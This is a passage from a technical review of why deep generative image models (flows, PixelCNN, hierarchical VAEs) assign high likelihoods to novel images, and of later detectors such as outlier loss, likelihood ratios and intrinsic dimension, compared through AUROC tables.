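The third method changes the training of the familiar-data model. For every general image $x_{\text{g}}$, Schirrmeister and colleagues add a penalty, the outlier loss:

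$$L_{\text{o}} = -\lambda\,\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{g}}(x_{\text{g}}) - \log p_{\text{in}}(x_{\text{g}})}{T}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty treats the log-ratio as the output of a two-way classifier, and it shrinks as the familiar-data model gives the general image a lower likelihood than the general model does. Log-likelihoods differ by hundreds or thousands of nats, so they are divided by a temperature $T$ of 1,000, and the weight $\lambda$ is 6,000. If both models give an image the same likelihood, the penalty is about 4,160. It falls to about 1,880 when the general model is ahead by 1,000 nats and to about 290 when it is ahead by 3,000.

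The table separates the effects for the model trained on CIFAR-10.

| Score | SVHN, ordinary training | SVHN, with outlier loss | LSUN, ordinary training | LSUN, with outlier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full likelihood | 0.088 | 0.955 | 0.693 | 0.949 |
| Last scale | 0.929 | 0.964 | 0.828 | 0.951 |
| Ratio to general flow | 0.939 | 0.986 | 0.892 | 0.941 |

The choice of scale makes a large difference with ordinary training but almost none with the outlier loss. With that loss, the full likelihood reaches 0.955 on SVHN, and switching to the last scale raises this to 0.964. On LSUN, the switch adds 0.002. Schirrmeister and colleagues list the 0.964 under the last scale in their summary of results, so it is easy to credit the last scale alone for it.

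The outlier loss works better than the older margin loss penalty, which reached 0.842 on SVHN and 0.820 on LSUN when used with the full likelihood. The outlier loss also seems to have generalised beyond its training images, unlike the flows that Kirichenko's group trained against a single dataset. The obvious difference is that the general images are more varied.

But a model trained on a million general photographs can learn to distinguish them from CIFAR-10 without estimating densities. Schirrmeister and colleagues tested this by training an ordinary classifier to separate CIFAR-10 from Tiny Images. It scored 0.93 on both SVHN and LSUN, a few hundredths below the flows. Most of what the outlier loss achieves on these tests can therefore be achieved with the extra images and no flow.

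The images that each score ranks as most familiar give some idea of what it measures. Among 120,000 Tiny Images, the full likelihood of an ordinarily trained flow ranked images of a single colour highest. The ratio ranked blue images highest, including some birds and planes. The last scale's top images were more varied and hard to interpret. This suggests that its score depends somewhat less on smoothness, but is little evidence that it recognises CIFAR-10's classes. When the flow was trained with the outlier loss, the top images for all three scores mostly looked like CIFAR-10.

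### Later detectors

Some later work instead gave fine detail more weight. Cai and Li (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models*, argue that an image's high frequencies contain the outlines of objects, while its low frequencies contain background colour and lighting. They subtract a blurred greyscale copy of the image from the sharp one, add the result to the image as a fourth channel, and train Glow on all four. To compute the score, they subtract the PNG file size, as in Serrà and colleagues' correction. They train the baselines in the same setting, again on CIFAR-10.

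| Novel data | Likelihood | Compression-based correction | Correction with the extra channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.070 | 0.883 | 0.915 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.858 | 0.961 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.007 | 0.712 | 0.874 |
| LSUN | 0.890 | 0.213 | 0.114 |

The extra fourth channel improves detection on the three plainer datasets but makes it much worse on LSUN, where the ordinary likelihood was already a good detector. The channel is computed from the other three, so it adds no new information about an image and only changes how much weight the details get. If it had made the flow more sensitive to content, detection on LSUN should have improved too.

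Most later detectors instead followed the other suggestion from 2020 and moved the flow onto pretrained features. *MSFlow* (2023), which detects defects in images, cites the finding about local pixel correlations as its reason. It still uses several scales, taking features from several stages of the pretrained network, because defects vary in size. *SAFe* (2026) trains a separate flow on each of three feature stages. Likelihoods from different stages are not directly comparable, so it normalises each one on held-out data before adding them up. Glow combines the contributions of its scales without this normalisation.

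Schmier, Koethe and Straehle (2022), in *Positive Difference Distribution for Image Outlier Detection using Normalizing Flows*, provide the most useful controlled comparison. They gave every method the same 128 features, from a network trained on ImageNet without labels, and used the same flow architecture throughout. One of the methods was the general-image ratio, with ImageNet as the general data. They also tested an objective of their own:

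$$\min_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[-\log p_\theta(y)\big],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of familiar images and $q$ that of general ones. The flow learns a density proportional to $p-q$ wherever this is positive, and close to zero elsewhere. In practice they stop pushing a general image's likelihood down once it passes a threshold, because otherwise the loss has no lower limit.

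They prefer a difference because a ratio can go wrong far from all the data. Suppose familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 1 and general inputs one with mean 0, both with variance 1. The log-ratio is then $x - 0.5$. At $x = 10$, nine standard deviations from the familiar mean, it equals 9.5, compared with 0.5 at that mean. The ratio would make this input look extremely familiar, although both densities are practically zero there. Their difference is also practically zero, so it correctly does not mark the input as familiar.

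These are the results with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

| Method, all on the same features | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Flow likelihood | 0.654 | 1.000 |
| Ratio to a general flow | 0.683 | 1.000 |
| Flow with margin loss | 0.650 | 0.999 |
| Flow trained on the difference | 0.903 | 0.998 |
| Nearest neighbours, no flow | 0.896 | 0.999 |

On pixels, the general-image ratio raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.088 to 0.939. On features it adds 0.029, which is less than the variation between runs, probably because the features have already lost most of the local detail that the ratio is meant to cancel. The difference objective helps, but measuring the distance to the nearest familiar images in the same feature space works about as well. That method needs no flow and no general images beyond those used to learn the features.

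Kim and Yoon found something similar with another kind of flow, ResFlow, trained on CIFAR-10. Its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.026 for detecting SVHN, and a likelihood ratio raised this to 0.851. Their own method uses a pretrained classifier's features to measure how similar each image is to the familiar ones, adds more noise to less similar images, and then computes the flow's likelihood. This method reached 0.992. But the AUROC was 0.994 when they gave the flow only the noise, without the image, and 0.995 when they used the similarity score alone.

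## From 2021: Whether the gain comes from semantics or from cancelling local detail

By 2021, several scores could detect SVHN where the plain likelihood had failed. Havtorn's group and Schirrmeister's group attributed their gains to the content that the upper levels represent. But the background and complexity corrections had produced similar gains without using levels, by removing pixel detail from the likelihood, so the upper levels might also help because they remove that detail.

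If the gain comes from semantic content, it should survive on near-distribution tests and be hard to reproduce with a model that has no upper levels. If it comes from cancelling local detail, any accurate model of local detail should be able to provide it, and it should shrink as the local statistics of the two datasets become more alike. Both explanations could be partly right, since removing thousands of bits of pixel detail could also uncover a weak signal about content.

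There is some direct evidence that upper levels represent content. Havtorn's group gave the same images to two hierarchical VAEs, one trained on clothing and one on digits, and found that the two models' features correlated strongly in the early layers and less towards the top. In a BIVA trained on faces, sunglasses turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared as the model generated more of its lower layers instead of inferring them from the image, and a long-haired man became a long-haired woman. So the upper levels of these models hold something more specific to the training data than edges and texture, but this doesn't show that the detection scores depend on it.

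### A model restricted to nearby pixels

Mingtian Zhang, Andi Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, built a detector with no latent variables. They trained two versions of PixelCNN on the same images. The full version predicts each pixel from a wide area above it and to its left. The local version uses only pixels within a distance $h$:

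$$p_l(x) = \prod_{i,j} p\big(x_{ij}\mid x_{[i-h:i-1,\;j-h:j+h]},\; x_{[i,\;j-h:j-1]}\big),$$

where $i$ is the row and $j$ the column. With $h=3$, this context contains 24 pixels. In an ordinary PixelCNN, each layer of 3×3 filters widens the context, so the local version uses 1×1 filters after its first layer. The images it generates are consistent from one pixel to the next but depict nothing recognisable.

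The table compares the two models in bits per dimension. The last column converts the difference to bits per image.

| Training data | Test images | Full model | Local model | Bits saved by wider context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 | about 400 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 | about 60 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 | about 86 |
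| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 | about −8 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 | about −31 |

Learning wider context saves the full model about 400 bits on a familiar photograph but none on a house number, and it makes predictions slightly worse on the handwritten characters. The high likelihoods of these novel images therefore come almost entirely from local features. Local prediction transfers so well that Mingtian Zhang's group also turned the local model into a file compressor. Trained only on CIFAR-10, it stores house numbers at 2.13 bits per dimension, compared with 2.93 for the general-purpose compressor FLIF.

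For detection, they assume that the full model is a product of a local part and a non-local part, $p_f(x) = p_l(x)\,p_{nl}(x)/Z$, where $Z$ is a constant. The non-local part is then proportional to the ratio of the two models:

$$\log p_{nl}(x) = \log p_f(x) - \log p_l(x) + \text{constant}.$$

A low value marks an image as novel. The choice of $h$ matters because a local model whose context covered the whole image would equal the full model, and every image would get the same score.

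These are the AUROCs, next to Serrà and colleagues' results for PixelCNN++ with the FLIF correction.

| Training data | Novel images | Full PixelCNN | Full-to-local ratio | PixelCNN++ with FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.074 | 1.000 | 0.967 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.361 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.113 | 0.969 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.602 | 0.949 | 0.776 |

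(The comparison in Mingtian Zhang's paper gives 0.535 for the last entry, which is Serrà and colleagues' figure for CIFAR-100.)

On SVHN, the local-model ratio does better than the last scale of Glow (0.929) and the hierarchical ratio with BIVA (0.891), so gains of this size do not require a latent hierarchy. The comparison with FLIF also fits the cancellation explanation, because the more accurate model of local detail gives the better detector. However, the full models also differ between those two columns, which could explain some of the difference.

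The CelebA result is harder to explain by plainness. Faces take more bits than CIFAR-10's photographs under the full model, so they lack the low bit count that gave house numbers a high likelihood. The ratio still raises the AUROC from 0.602 to 0.949, so some information beyond a three-pixel radius separates faces from CIFAR-10 fairly well.

What the wider context captures need not be content. It saves 400 bits on a familiar photograph, but the object's class accounts for at most 3.3 of them. Most of the saving must come from other regularities that extend beyond three pixels, such as gradual shading, long edges and coarse texture. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the idea that detectors need upper latent levels, but much weaker evidence against the idea that content contributes to the gain.

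CIFAR-100 could have helped separate the two explanations, since its photographs resemble CIFAR-10's in local statistics. Mingtian Zhang's group left it out because it shares classes with CIFAR-10. This is a fair objection, but both explanations predict success on all the remaining tests.

### Densities and coordinates

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) raise a problem that would remain even if a model matched the training distribution exactly. Density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on the coordinates that describe the data. An invertible change of coordinates therefore alters the density, by the same change-of-variables formula that flows use.

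Suppose that the brightness $b$ of a pixel is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so all values look equally likely. The same pixel can be described by $h = b^2$, which carries the same information. The density of $h$ is $1/(2b)$, which is 2 at $b = 0.25$ and about 0.62 at $b = 0.81$, so the darker pixel now looks more than three times as likely. With $\sqrt b$ in place of $b^2$, the densities are 1 and 1.8, so the brighter pixel looks more likely. Such changes are common in image processing. For example, software does something close to squaring when it converts stored pixel values to light intensities.

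Le Lan and Dinh prove that such changes can produce almost any ranking. Take any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number. Keep all the coordinates except the last, and replace the last one by

$$\int_0^{x_D}\frac{p_X(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt.$$

In the new coordinates, the density at every point equals $s(x)$. The squared brightness is the case $s(b) = 1/(2b)$. They also show that requiring the data to follow a particular distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, does not help, because in two or more dimensions a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution.

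They conclude from this that a detector needs an explicit assumption about novel data, which can be stated as a ratio of two densities. Changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. In the brightness example, dividing the uniform density by a background density of $2b$ gives 2 and 0.62, both in the original coordinates and after squaring. The squared coordinates gave the same values without a background model, so choosing coordinates amounts to implicitly choosing a background distribution.

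The argument shows that a density ranking has no special status, but it doesn't by itself explain the failures on SVHN. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values, and relabelling those values would leave the probabilities unchanged, but its AUROC on SVHN was only 0.113. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction does not carry over directly to discrete data, although they point out that the choice of which inputs to treat as identical can be just as arbitrary.

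### One scale of a flow

The last-scale score $c_3(x)$ is the log-density of $h_2$, the variables that the first two scales pass on. The flow therefore learns the coordinates in which this density is measured, whereas the likelihood of a whole flow at least uses fixed coordinates, the pixel values.

Suppose the second scale applied one more invertible function $g$ to $h_2$, and the third scale began by undoing it. The flow as a whole would compute the same latent variables, but the contributions would change:

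$$c_2' = c_2 + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial h_2}\right|,\qquad c_3' = c_3 - \log\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial h_2}\right|.$$

The two changes cancel in the total, so training doesn't favor either version. Suppose $h_2$ were the single brightness value above and $g$ squared it. The two pixels' $c_3$ values, previously tied at 0, would become 0.69 for the darker pixel and −0.48 for the brighter one, and $c_2$ would change by the opposite amounts. A real Glow is limited to functions $g$ that its layers can apply and undo, but its coupling layers rescale some variables by amounts that depend on others, and such rescaling can alter a ranking.

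So Le Lan and Dinh's argument applies fully to the last-scale score. Its good result on SVHN depends on the coordinates that training happened to produce. The result was not a fluke of one run, since Schirrmeister and colleagues report an average of 0.929 over three random seeds, which means every run scored at least about 0.79. The architecture and training procedure seem to favour useful coordinates, but another flow that assigns every image the same likelihood as this one could in principle have a useless last scale.

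### The ratio between bounds

The hierarchical ratio $\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}$ avoids this problem, at least in its simple form. Recoding the pixels multiplies $p_\theta(x\mid z)$ by a factor that depends only on the image. This factor appears in both bounds and cancels, along with $\log p_\theta(x)$, when one is subtracted from the other. Recoding the latent variables within a layer has no effect either, because a KL divergence compares two distributions in the same coordinates. The upper-level bound $\mathcal{L}^{>k}$ keeps the pixel factor when used alone as a score, which is another reason to prefer the ratio.

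However, the ratio still depends on how the model divides information among its layers, and the likelihood does not determine that. Consider an image with two independent pixels, $x_a$ and $x_b$, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 3. In model A, pixel $a$ follows the small two-layer model used earlier to illustrate the ratio, so its upper latent helps to predict its lower one. For pixel $b$, the upper latent does nothing, and the lower latent has a fixed prior with variance 2. If the encoder is exact,

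$$\mathrm{LLR}^{>1}_A = 0.77 + \frac{x_a^2}{9} + \frac{x_b^2}{3}.$$

Model B swaps the roles of the two pixels. For any given image, both models give the same likelihood and ELBO. But model A scores $(3, 0)$ at 1.77 and $(0, 3)$ at 3.77, while model B reverses the two scores. The ratio is high for whatever the upper latents fail to predict, so it detects unfamiliar content only if those latents encode content.

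The hierarchical ratio also removes local detail less directly than the local-model ratio. The local-model ratio subtracts what nearby pixels predict, whereas $\mathrm{LLR}^{>k}$ subtracts what the upper latents predict and keeps the net gain from the lower ones. That gain can still be larger for a detailed image than for a plain one, which would explain why Havtorn's CIFAR-10 models gave familiar photographs a higher average ratio than house numbers at $k=1$. So the cancellation explanation fits the flows better than it fits this score.

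### Small errors in small regions

Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no score computed from a single image can beat chance against every possible novel distribution. The proof changes the images while keeping the distribution of scores fixed. For example, if the familiar data follow a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and the score is log-density, every point can be moved onto the diagonal without changing its distance from the centre. The moved points look nothing like the originals, but their scores have the same distribution, so the AUROC is 0.5.

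The result applies to the hierarchical ratio and the last-scale score as much as to the likelihood. Comparing detectors makes sense only after we specify which novel images matter. A likelihood ratio specifies them through its denominator. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, dividing the true familiar density by the density of the novel data gives the best possible test for that novel data. The local-model ratio would therefore be ideal for detecting the local model's own samples, which have the texture of CIFAR-10 but no objects. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* uses a similar argument to defend likelihood ratios as a principled method and not just a repair.

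Lily Zhang's group then ask why models give house numbers high likelihoods. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues had proposed one answer in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019). If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most likely sequence of a thousand tosses is all heads, but almost every actual sequence contains about 250 tails. House numbers might likewise have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 and still almost never occur. If so, a detector should flag images with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with unusually low ones.

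Lily Zhang's group objects that this explanation treats house numbers as possible samples from the CIFAR-10 distribution. If they were, no detector could separate the two datasets perfectly, and a worse model could be a better detector. The group demonstrated the second consequence by treating a pretrained Glow as the true distribution and training another Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The copy was a worse model than the original, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45, but it was better at detecting CelebA images, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96.

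They find it more plausible that the true distribution gives house numbers a probability of zero and that the model is slightly wrong. A very small error is enough to rank novel images above familiar ones. Suppose there are a million familiar images, all equally likely, and 10,000 novel ones. A model that moves 1% of its probability to the novel images gives each of them a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each familiar image has left. This lowers the average log-likelihood by only 0.01 nats. With 100 novel images, moving 0.01% of the probability has the same effect on the ranking, with a reduction of only 0.0001 nats. The model would then generate a novel image once in 10,000 draws.

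This works when the novel images occupy a much smaller region than the familiar ones. Smooth images plausibly do, since far fewer combinations of pixel values make a smooth pattern than a textured one. On this account, the successful scores compensate for the model assigning too much density to smooth images. They may do little for a novel dataset that the model gets wrong in some other way.

The two groups disagree about whether the datasets overlap. Lily Zhang's group respond to the coordinate argument by saying that a point with zero density keeps zero density under any change of coordinates, so a perfect model would still rank every familiar image above it. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even the faintest Gaussian noise makes the two distributions overlap everywhere, and they advise scepticism about the assumption that the datasets are completely separate. They are right about Gaussian noise,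 but flows usually train with uniform noise no wider than one pixel level, which spreads each image over a small cube that no other image shares. The assumption therefore seems reasonable for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but it helps little in practice because the trained models give every image a positive density.

### Intrinsic dimension

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, turned the idea of small regions into a detector. Their central quantity is local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which an image can vary while staying where the model concentrates its probability. A point on a circle in the plane has a local intrinsic dimension of 1 because it can move only along the circle.

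A mixture of two Gaussian clouds in three dimensions shows how a low-dimensional region can have a high density. The familiar cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.001 in the third, like a sheet. The novel cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in the other two, like a thread. Even if the model draws from the thread only 1% of the time, the density at the thread's centre is about ten times that at the sheet's centre, because the thread has a thousandth of the sheet's volume. Kamkari and colleagues therefore treat an image as familiar only if both its likelihood and its dimension are high enough.

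For a flow, the estimated dimension is the number of singular values above a threshold in the Jacobian of the map from latents to images. Each singular value measures how strongly the map stretches space in one direction. Calibrating the threshold so that the average dimension of training images matches an estimate from their nearest neighbours gave an AUROC of 0.936 on SVHN, compared with 0.730 for a tiny fixed threshold.

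The table shows their results for flows trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with two older corrections on the same flows.

| Score | CIFAR-10 model, SVHN novel | SVHN model, CIFAR-10 novel |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.063 | 0.987 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.936 | 0.014 |
| Both | 0.936 | 0.987 |
| Complexity correction | 0.835 | 0.771 |
| Background-model ratio | 0.299 | 0.302 |

Both corrections do much worse than the ordinary likelihood when the model is trained on the plainer images. Kamkari and colleagues suggest that researchers have tailored such methods to the better-known case, in which the novel images are the plainer ones. Mingtian Zhang's group did not test their ratio on a model trained on SVHN, so it may have the same weakness.

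The combination's perfect-looking AUROC comes from choosing, for each false alarm rate, the pair of thresholds that catches the most novel images, which requires knowing which images are novel. One threshold can be so low that it never flags anything, and in both columns the combined result equals the better of the two single scores. A deployed detector would have to fix both thresholds beforehand and accept the false alarms from each.

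The flows in this experiment have seven scales, but the method matches the last scale of Glow on SVHN without singling out the coarse ones. The dimension does not seem to measure content either. Ranked by dimension alone, almost every CIFAR-10 photograph counts as more familiar than the house numbers the model was trained on, as it would if ranked by compressed file size. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) had attributed the failures to the lower entropy of simple datasets, and dimension is another measure of simplicity.

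Kamkari and colleagues reject poor model fit as the explanation, because flows give their own generated images even lower likelihoods than novel ones. With the CIFAR-10 flow, the likelihood separates generated images from house numbers with an AUROC of only 0.014. This doesn't rule out estimation error, though. In Lily Zhang's counting example, nearly every image the model generates is familiar and has a slightly lower probability than the novel images. The two accounts largely match, since in both the model places high density in a region too small to matter for generation. Neither explains why that region so often contains real datasets, so Kamkari and colleagues rely on the local pixel correlations that Kirichenko's group and Schirrmeister's group had found.

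The gains from dimension vary by dataset. For a flow trained on FashionMNIST, the two thresholds reach an AUROC of 0.951 on MNIST's digits but only 0.596 on EMNIST, an extension of MNIST with handwritten letters, although letters are no closer to clothing than digits are. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, they raise the AUROC from 0.391 to 0.655 on CelebA, from 0.521 to 0.562 on CIFAR-100, and from 0.485 to 0.491 on TinyImageNet. CIFAR-100's photographs are about as complex as CIFAR-10's, so a score that measures simplicity would barely separate the two.

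## From 2022: Upper levels that carry too little information

The hierarchical ratio depends on upper latents that encode content, and adding layers to a VAE doesn't ensure that they do. In Li and colleagues' FashionMNIST model, for example, the top layers had collapsed and produced something like a T-shirt whatever the input. Work from 2022 onwards tried to get more information into the upper layers, or to correct VAE scores without relying on those layers.

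### Why a layer goes unused

Every layer's KL term counts against the ELBO. If the pixels depend directly only on $z_1$, information in an upper layer can repay its cost in just one way, by making the layers below it easier to predict. Li's group writes the average cost of the layers above $k$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z_{>k}\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z_{>k})\big)\big] = I_q(x;z_{>k}) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z_{>k})\,\|\,p_\theta(z_{>k})\big).$$

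Here $I_q$ is the mutual information, which measures how much the upper latents reveal about the image, and $q_\phi(z_{>k})$ is the encoder's distribution averaged over the dataset. The ELBO subtracts the whole expression, so the group concludes that maximising it discourages information in the upper layers.

This seems a bit too strong, because reductions in the lower layers' loss can fully offset what the upper layers add. With a perfect encoder, the ELBO equals $\log p_\theta(x)$ however the model divides information among its layers. But real encoders make errors at each layer they infer, and a layer that carries no information about the image adds no error of its own. If two arrangements fit the images equally well, the ELBO therefore tends to be higher for the one that leaves hard-to-infer layers empty. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) identifies another cause, proving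 that in linear VAEs with two latent levels, letting the encoder learn its own variance can lead to collapse.

Kuzina and Tomczak (2023), in *Discouraging posterior collapse in hierarchical Variational Autoencoders using context*, tested the claim that top-down inference prevents posterior collapse. They trained four top-down models on MNIST, with 4 to 10 layers and roughly the same number of parameters. They counted a latent variable as active if its average value varied noticeably from image to image. As the number of latent variables grew from 490 to 1,225, the share that were active fell from 38.3% to 33.6%.

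The number of active variables still rose, from about 190 to about 410, and the likelihood improved, so many of the unused variables may have been surplus. The published shares show that top-down inference leaves many variables unused, but they cover all the layers together, so they don't show whether the unused ones are at the top, which is what matters for detection.

### What collapse does to the scores

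Suppose the layers above $k$ ignore the image completely, so that $q_\phi(z_{>k}\mid x) = p_\theta(z_{>k})$. The prior and encoder terms in the upper-level bound then cancel, leaving

$$\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(z)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big].$$

The model now draws every latent at random, so the bound measures how well the image matches images that have nothing to do with it. If the decoder is a Gaussian with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$, and $m$ is the average of the images it generates, this becomes

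$$\mathcal{L}^{>k}(x) = \text{constant} - \frac{\lVert x-m\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \mathrm{LLR}^{>k}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x) + \frac{\lVert x-m\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The bound used alone gives images close to the average the highest familiarity scores. The ratio adds the same distance to the ELBO, so high-contrast images tend to score as novel and plain ones as familiar.

A small example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose familiar inputs are single numbers in two groups, around −3 and 3. In model A, the upper latent chooses the group, the lower latent varies around the group's centre with a variance of 1, and the decoder adds noise with a variance of 1. In model B, the lower latent has the same overall distribution as in A, but the upper latent has no effect on it. Each input therefore has exactly the same density under both models. With perfect encoders, the scores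 in nats are as follows.

| Input | $-\log p(x)$, both models | $\mathrm{LLR}^{>1}$, model A | $\mathrm{LLR}^{>1}$, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (familiar) | 1.96 | 0.15 | 8.46 |
| 0 (novel) | 3.52 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

The likelihood correctly ranks 0 as more novel than 3. The ratio in model A does too, because the upper latent predicts the lower one well at 3 and badly at 0. In model B, the ratio wrongly ranks 3 as more novel than 0, because the model predicts the wrong group half the time for a familiar input, while 0 is never very far from the prediction.

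Collapse in a trained VAE is usually partial, so the effect should be milder. Li's group describes it as a loss of contrast. The lower latents that the model generates differ from the inferred ones for both familiar and novel images, so the scores of the two groups move closer together.

### When the bottom layer is enough

An earlier argument suggests that the upper layers can be redundant even when training succeeds perfectly. Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models*, consider a hierarchical VAE that has reached the highest possible ELBO. Its encoder then matches the true posterior, and its images follow the data distribution. Start from any image and repeat two steps:

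$$z_1 \sim q_\phi(z_1\mid x), \qquad x \sim p_\theta(x\mid z_1).$$

Under mild conditions, this chain eventually produces images from the data distribution. This is because, at the optimum, the encoder and decoder are the two conditional distributions of a single joint distribution over $x$ and $z_1$, and alternating between them is Gibbs sampling from that joint distribution. The chain never uses $z_2$ or any level above it. Zhao and colleagues tried it with a three-layer model trained on MNIST, and the digits looked about as good as those generated from the whole hierarchy.

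However, the result doesn't imply that the upper layers carry no information. The chain uses the encoder at every step, whereas generating an image in one pass still requires the upper layers to produce a plausible $z_1$. In the same paper's three-layer models of MNIST and SVHN, resampling the noise in the top layer changed almost everything about the generated image, while resampling it in the lower layers made only minor local changes. This is the opposite of collapse, but it can also be a problem for detection, because a top layer that specifies nearly everything may encode a novel image in detail. Inferring the lower layers then adds little, and the ratio stays low.

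Zhao and colleagues also doubt that this kind of model can learn a hierarchy from objects to parts. At the optimum, the encoder's distribution for each layer given the layers above must match the model's conditional prior, which is normally Gaussian. But the parts of a given kind of object are unlikely to follow a single Gaussian, since a dog, for example, may be lying down or running. They add that a generative model cannot discard position and size the way a classifier can, because it has to draw the second eye of a face at the same size as the first and in the right place.

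Their alternative, the variational ladder autoencoder, gives all the latents one non-hierarchical prior and connects some of them to the image through deeper networks than others. It learned clearer feature hierarchies, but these are not enough by themselves to make likelihood-based detection work. *Learning Hierarchical Features with Joint Latent Space Energy-Based Prior* (2023) reports that it reached an AUROC of only 0.199 with FashionMNIST as the familiar data and MNIST as the novel data. A model of about the same size with a learned, more flexible prior reached 0.897, still below the hierarchical ratio's 0.984.

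### Global structure and object category

The best evidence that upper latents can matter comes from much deeper models. *Very Deep VAEs Generalize Autoregressive Models and Can Outperform Them on Images* (Child, 2020) trained top-down VAEs with up to 78 layers, arranged on grids from 1×1 to the full resolution. In one experiment, Child inferred the latents up to a certain resolution from a 256×256 photograph of a face, then sampled the rest from the model with reduced randomness. The low-resolution latents almost completely determined the global features of the face, although they made up less than 1% of all the latents.

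Child found no sign of collapse in these models, which enlarged their coarse grids by copying each value to its neighbours. But when the models used a learned enlargement instead, they could leave the layers at 1×1 or 4×4 unused.

The top layers also contributed few bits. On ImageNet at 32×32 pixels, Child kept 48 layers but moved some from the coarse grids to the fine ones. The loss fell from 3.98 to 3.95 bits per dimension, a drop of about 90 bits per image. Child suggests that global features account for less of an image's information than local detail and texture.

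Every image in the face experiment shows a face, so the experiment doesn't test whether the top latents would separate one kind of object from another. Latents can capture global structure without capturing object category. For example, a bird and an aeroplane can both appear as a dark shape in the middle of a pale sky, and latents that record this layout would be similar for both. The category carries at most 3.3 bits on CIFAR-10, so a model can gain much more from using its top layers for layout, lighting and overall colour.

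To prevent collapse, Kuzina and Tomczak fix the top latent in advance as the low-frequency part of the image, in effect a compressed, blurry copy, and train a diffusion model as its prior. This layer can't collapse because it is calculated directly from the image. It contains plenty of global structure, but nothing in its construction singles out categories. The method also changes the architecture, so if this model used its latents better, the improvement couldn't be attributed to preventing collapse alone.

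More information at the top does not necessarily improve detection either. In *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer kept the total number of latent variables fixed and varied the ratio $r$ between the size of each layer and the one below. With $N$ layers and a budget of $b$ variables, layer $i$ gets

$$l_i = b\,\frac{(1-r)\,r^{\,i-1}}{1-r^N}.$$

They trained three-layer models on CIFAR-10 with 228 latent variables and scored images with $\mathrm{LLR}^{>2}$. The estimated information in the top layer kept rising with $r$, but detection was best at $r = 0.25$, which gives layers of 170, 43 and 11 variables. At $r = 0.75$ the top layer has about 55 variables and carries much more information, but detection was worse. At $r = 0.1$ the top layer has only two variables, and detection was worst.

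The best ratio was 0.5 for MNIST and 0.75 for FashionMNIST, so no single setting suits every dataset. The experiment separates the effect of how the latent variables are divided from the effect of their total number, which few others do. But the best ratios come from tests on the novel datasets themselves, so they have the same weakness as choosing $k$ by its AUROC.

### Rewarding every level for reconstruction

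Li and colleagues tried to fill the upper layers by changing only the training objective. The ordinary ELBO rewards reconstruction from latents that the encoder inferred at every level. Their informative loss averages the reconstruction over all the possible cut-off levels:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(z_{\le k}\mid z_{>k})\,q_\phi(z_{>k}\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big] - \sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{KL}_l,$$

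where $\mathrm{KL}_l$ is the KL term of layer $l$. For each $k$, the encoder infers the layers above $k$ and the model generates the rest, so even the top layer has to help reconstruct the image by itself. The group calls a model trained this way an informative hierarchical VAE.

The objective is closely related to the bounds used for detection. For top-down inference, it can be rearranged into

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\mathcal{L}^{>k} - \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(1-\frac{l}{L}\Big)\mathrm{KL}_l.$$

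The first part is the average of the upper-level bounds. The second is an extra penalty on information, with a weight that is largest at the bottom layer and zero at the top. In a three-layer model, the extra weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which pushes information upwards.

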